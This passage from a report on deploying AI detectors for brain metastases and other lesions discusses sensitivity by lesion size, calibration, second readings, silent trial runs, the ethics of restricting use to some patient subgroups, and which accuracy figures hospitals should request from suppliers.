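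**Stating a lesion size below which an unmarked scan offers no reassurance** suits metastasis detection, because clinics can't screen out patients with small lesions before running the software. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have one tiny metastasis and the rest have none. The table shows how much an unmarked scan should reassure the radiologist, assuming false marks are equally common in both groups.

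| Software's sensitivity for the tiny lesion | Chance of a metastasis before the software runs | Chance if it leaves the lesion's location unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 78% (calculated for VBrain, under 5 mm) | 10% | 2.4% |
| 51% (best model of Xu and colleagues, under 3 mm) | 10% | 5.2% |
| 15% (detector of Rudie and colleagues, under 3 mm) | 10% | 8.6% |

A radiologist using the weakest detector should search the scan almost as if the software had not run. To set the lesion size limit, a hospital needs sensitivity figures for narrow ranges of lesion size, measured on slices about as thick as its own.

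**Changing the alarm threshold** for a subgroup requires data from that subgroup on how many lesions the detector finds and how many false marks it makes at several settings. Removing the size filter from the scale-aware detector described earlier added about 14 false marks for each extra metastasis it found. That may be acceptable when a doctor is planning radiosurgery and can dismiss a mark in seconds, but not on routine meningioma scans, where the detector would find almost no extra metastases.

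The software's probabilities are a poor basis for choosing its threshold unless someone has checked them against real outcomes (calibration). Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4%. Ruffle and colleagues did not calibrate their model, so a hospital could not set its threshold at 0.05 and expect it to flag patients with a risk of 5% or more.

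**Requiring a second reading in patients with several lesions** addresses the risk that a radiologist stops searching once the software has marked enough lesions. Based on the earlier figures for a detector with 78% sensitivity, a radiologist reading a scan with ten metastases under 5 mm would miss an average of 1.3 after a full search and 2.8 after checking only the marks. A second reader who finds 69% of the remaining lesions without seeing the marks would reduce those averages to 0.4 and 0.9. These reduced figures are optimistic because lesions that one reader misses tend to be hard for the next to find. Studies would need to count how many lesions second readers actually add.

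Second readings take radiologists' time, so giving more of them to one group of patients can leave fewer for others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a similar conflict in lung cancer screening, where only 3% of people could be scanned. Favouring the most deprived fifth of the population raised that group's benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 people and lowered the overall benefit by at most 0.8. A hospital could similarly compare what patients with several lesions gain from priority for second readings with what other patients lose.

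**Running the software silently first** means it analyses scans while radiologists report them without seeing its output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, recommends this, followed by a small pilot and then full use. The silent period is the hospital's best chance to measure accuracy, because the software cannot yet influence the reports it is compared with. Measuring sensitivity for lesions under 5 mm to within 8 percentage points would take about 100 confirmed lesions of that size, which roughly 60 patients like those in the Stanford test would supply.

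Silent running also shows how many lesions the software finds that radiologists overlooked, which is the upper limit on how many more it could help them find. Some of those will be untreated metastases, so the hospital should decide beforehand who checks marks that don't match the radiologist's report, and how soon. The pilot then tests how radiologists react to the marks, which they don't see during silent running.

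**Declining** is the right choice if no group that the hospital sees often would gain enough to justify the effort of using the tool. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for that effort. A department decides how many patients it would be willing to run a perfect tool on to find one extra case, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the number is 200, it subtracts 0.005, so a gain of 0.034 falls to 0.029 and a gain of 0.003 becomes a loss of 0.002.

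### The argument over restricting use

Restricting the software protects patients it would harm, but it also withholds help from patients who would benefit, though less than others. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) would offer a program to everyone if it does more good than harm even in a group for which it is less accurate, and they would publish its accuracy for that group. If it does the group net harm, they would withhold it from that group, tell people why, and urgently collect the missing data.

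One of their examples is a University of Cambridge program that predicts outcomes in breast cancer. Its developers built it on data from almost a million women and did not offer it for men, who account for about one in a hundred cases. Delaying the program until it worked for men would have been what philosophers call levelling down, because many women would have gone without its help and no man would have been better off.

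In a numerical example from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, offering a lifestyle programme for diabetes prevention to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants, but only by making both groups worse off. Similarly, the easiest way to give a brain tumour detector equal sensitivity for large and small metastases would be to make it miss more of the large ones.

An excluded group may stay excluded, however. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that a company allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to collect data on everyone else, and they want regulators to hold the company to a plan. They also assume that excluded patients receive the same care as before, which would not be true if a radiology department cut the time allowed for reading scans because the software had made most of them faster to read.

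The enhancement model did worst on children, who are also among the patients who would gain most from avoiding gadolinium. Excluding them would protect them from the model's misses but deny them the chance to avoid the injection. Using the model only to add an injection to scans that would not otherwise include one would also protect them from its misses, but it would not reduce their exposure to gadolinium.

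The case for restricting use is strongest where the software is often wrong, because wrong advice can leave doctors worse off than no advice. The 2026 review describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. It also cites a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions lowered doctors' accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and adding explanations did not help. An average gain can hide a small subgroup in which the software is often wrong.

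Weak subgroup data can point the wrong way, though. Suppose AI help improves accuracy by 5 points overall, but one tumour type shows a loss of 2 points with a standard error of 5. If true effects typically vary between tumour types by about 3 points, the best estimate for this type combines its own result with the overall one, giving more weight to whichever is more certain:

5 + (−2 − 5) × 3² / (3² + 5²) = 3.1 points

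The apparent loss is more likely to be a gain, so withholding the software would probably harm these patients. If a larger study had a standard error of 1 point, the same calculation would give a loss of 1.3 points, and restricting the software's use would be reasonable.

A hospital should not restrict use just because a subgroup's gain fails to reach statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the best expected result, whether or not the difference is significant, and treat uncertainty as a reason to collect more data. A hospital needs less data when the cause of harm is known. For example, a program whose skull-stripping step cuts away part of a skull-base meningioma will do the same at the next hospital. A known cause like this also meets several of the usual credibility criteria for subgroup claims.

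### Predicting benefit from several features at once

Each patient belongs to several subgroups at once. A lesion may be a small metastasis, one of twelve, on a scan with thick slices, and a hospital can't tell from separate results for each feature how well the AI will perform on that lesion. Medical trials have the same problem. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) addresses it with guidance from a panel of 16 experts on how the effect of a treatment varies between patients.

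Kent and colleagues warn that dividing patients by one feature at a time tends to produce both false positives and false negatives. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applied the guidance to a stroke trial, adds that risk factors often cluster in the same patients. Small lesion size, multiple lesions and metastatic disease also cluster.

In the approach recommended most often, researchers first use several features to predict each patient's risk of a bad outcome, then compare the treatment's absolute effect in low-risk and high-risk patients. In RITA-3, a trial of invasive treatment for acute heart disease, the highest-risk eighth of patients had bad outcomes at about eight times the rate of the lowest-risk quarter. The benefits outweighed the harms in the high-risk patients, but the low-risk patients did not benefit.

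PATH is about treatments, but it also applies well to AI assistance if the "bad outcome" is a lesion the radiologist would miss. In the Baoding study, the software helped radiologists recover about 73% of the lesions they had missed, whatever the size. Suppose that false alarms and extra work are as bad as missing 2 lesions in every 100. For lesions of 3 mm or less, which radiologists missed 46.5% of the time, the net gain would be about 32 lesions per 100. For large tumours that radiologists miss 1% of the time, there would be a net loss of about 1.3 lesions per 100. The benefit and harm would be equal where radiologists miss about 2.7% of lesions.

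Researchers could predict the chance of a miss from lesion size, lesion number, tumour type, slice thickness and the reader's experience, and publish the gain from the software at each level of predicted risk. Kent and colleagues caution against building such a model on the untreated group alone, which in a reader study would be the unaided readings, because it can exaggerate differences in benefit. A lesion that a radiologist missed through a moment's inattention would look difficult, and finding it on the aided reading would look like help from the software.

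Variation between subgroups matters only if it is large enough to change the deployment decision. For example, if AI help adds 8 points for metastases and 3 for meningiomas, and both gains are worth having, the difference is no reason to treat the two groups differently.

### What to ask the supplier for

Reporting guidelines make some of the necessary figures easier to find. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum standards for such studies, including an item on the software's intended use and how it fits into existing clinical work. Without this information, a hospital cannot tell which row of a prevalence table applies to it.

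TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction models, has 27 items, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 that ask developers to consider underserved patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends that every study report a few of them, including a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

Following a guideline does not guarantee that a study contains the breakdown a buyer needs. Ruffle and colleagues followed the TRIPOD guideline for AI and published the prevalence table, but they do not give sensitivity by tumour size within each tumour type. A hospital should therefore ask for these figures directly, as counts rather than percentages:

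- lesions found and missed in each size band (under 3 mm, 3 to 5 mm, 5 to 10 mm, and larger), separately for each tumour type
- false marks per scan in patients with no lesion, one lesion and several
- the share of patients in the test with the finding, the slice thickness, and whether any test hospital also supplied training scans
- lesions that radiologists found with and without the software in the same size bands, and how often they accepted its wrong marks
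- sensitivity and false marks at two or three other alarm thresholds
- the software version behind each of these results
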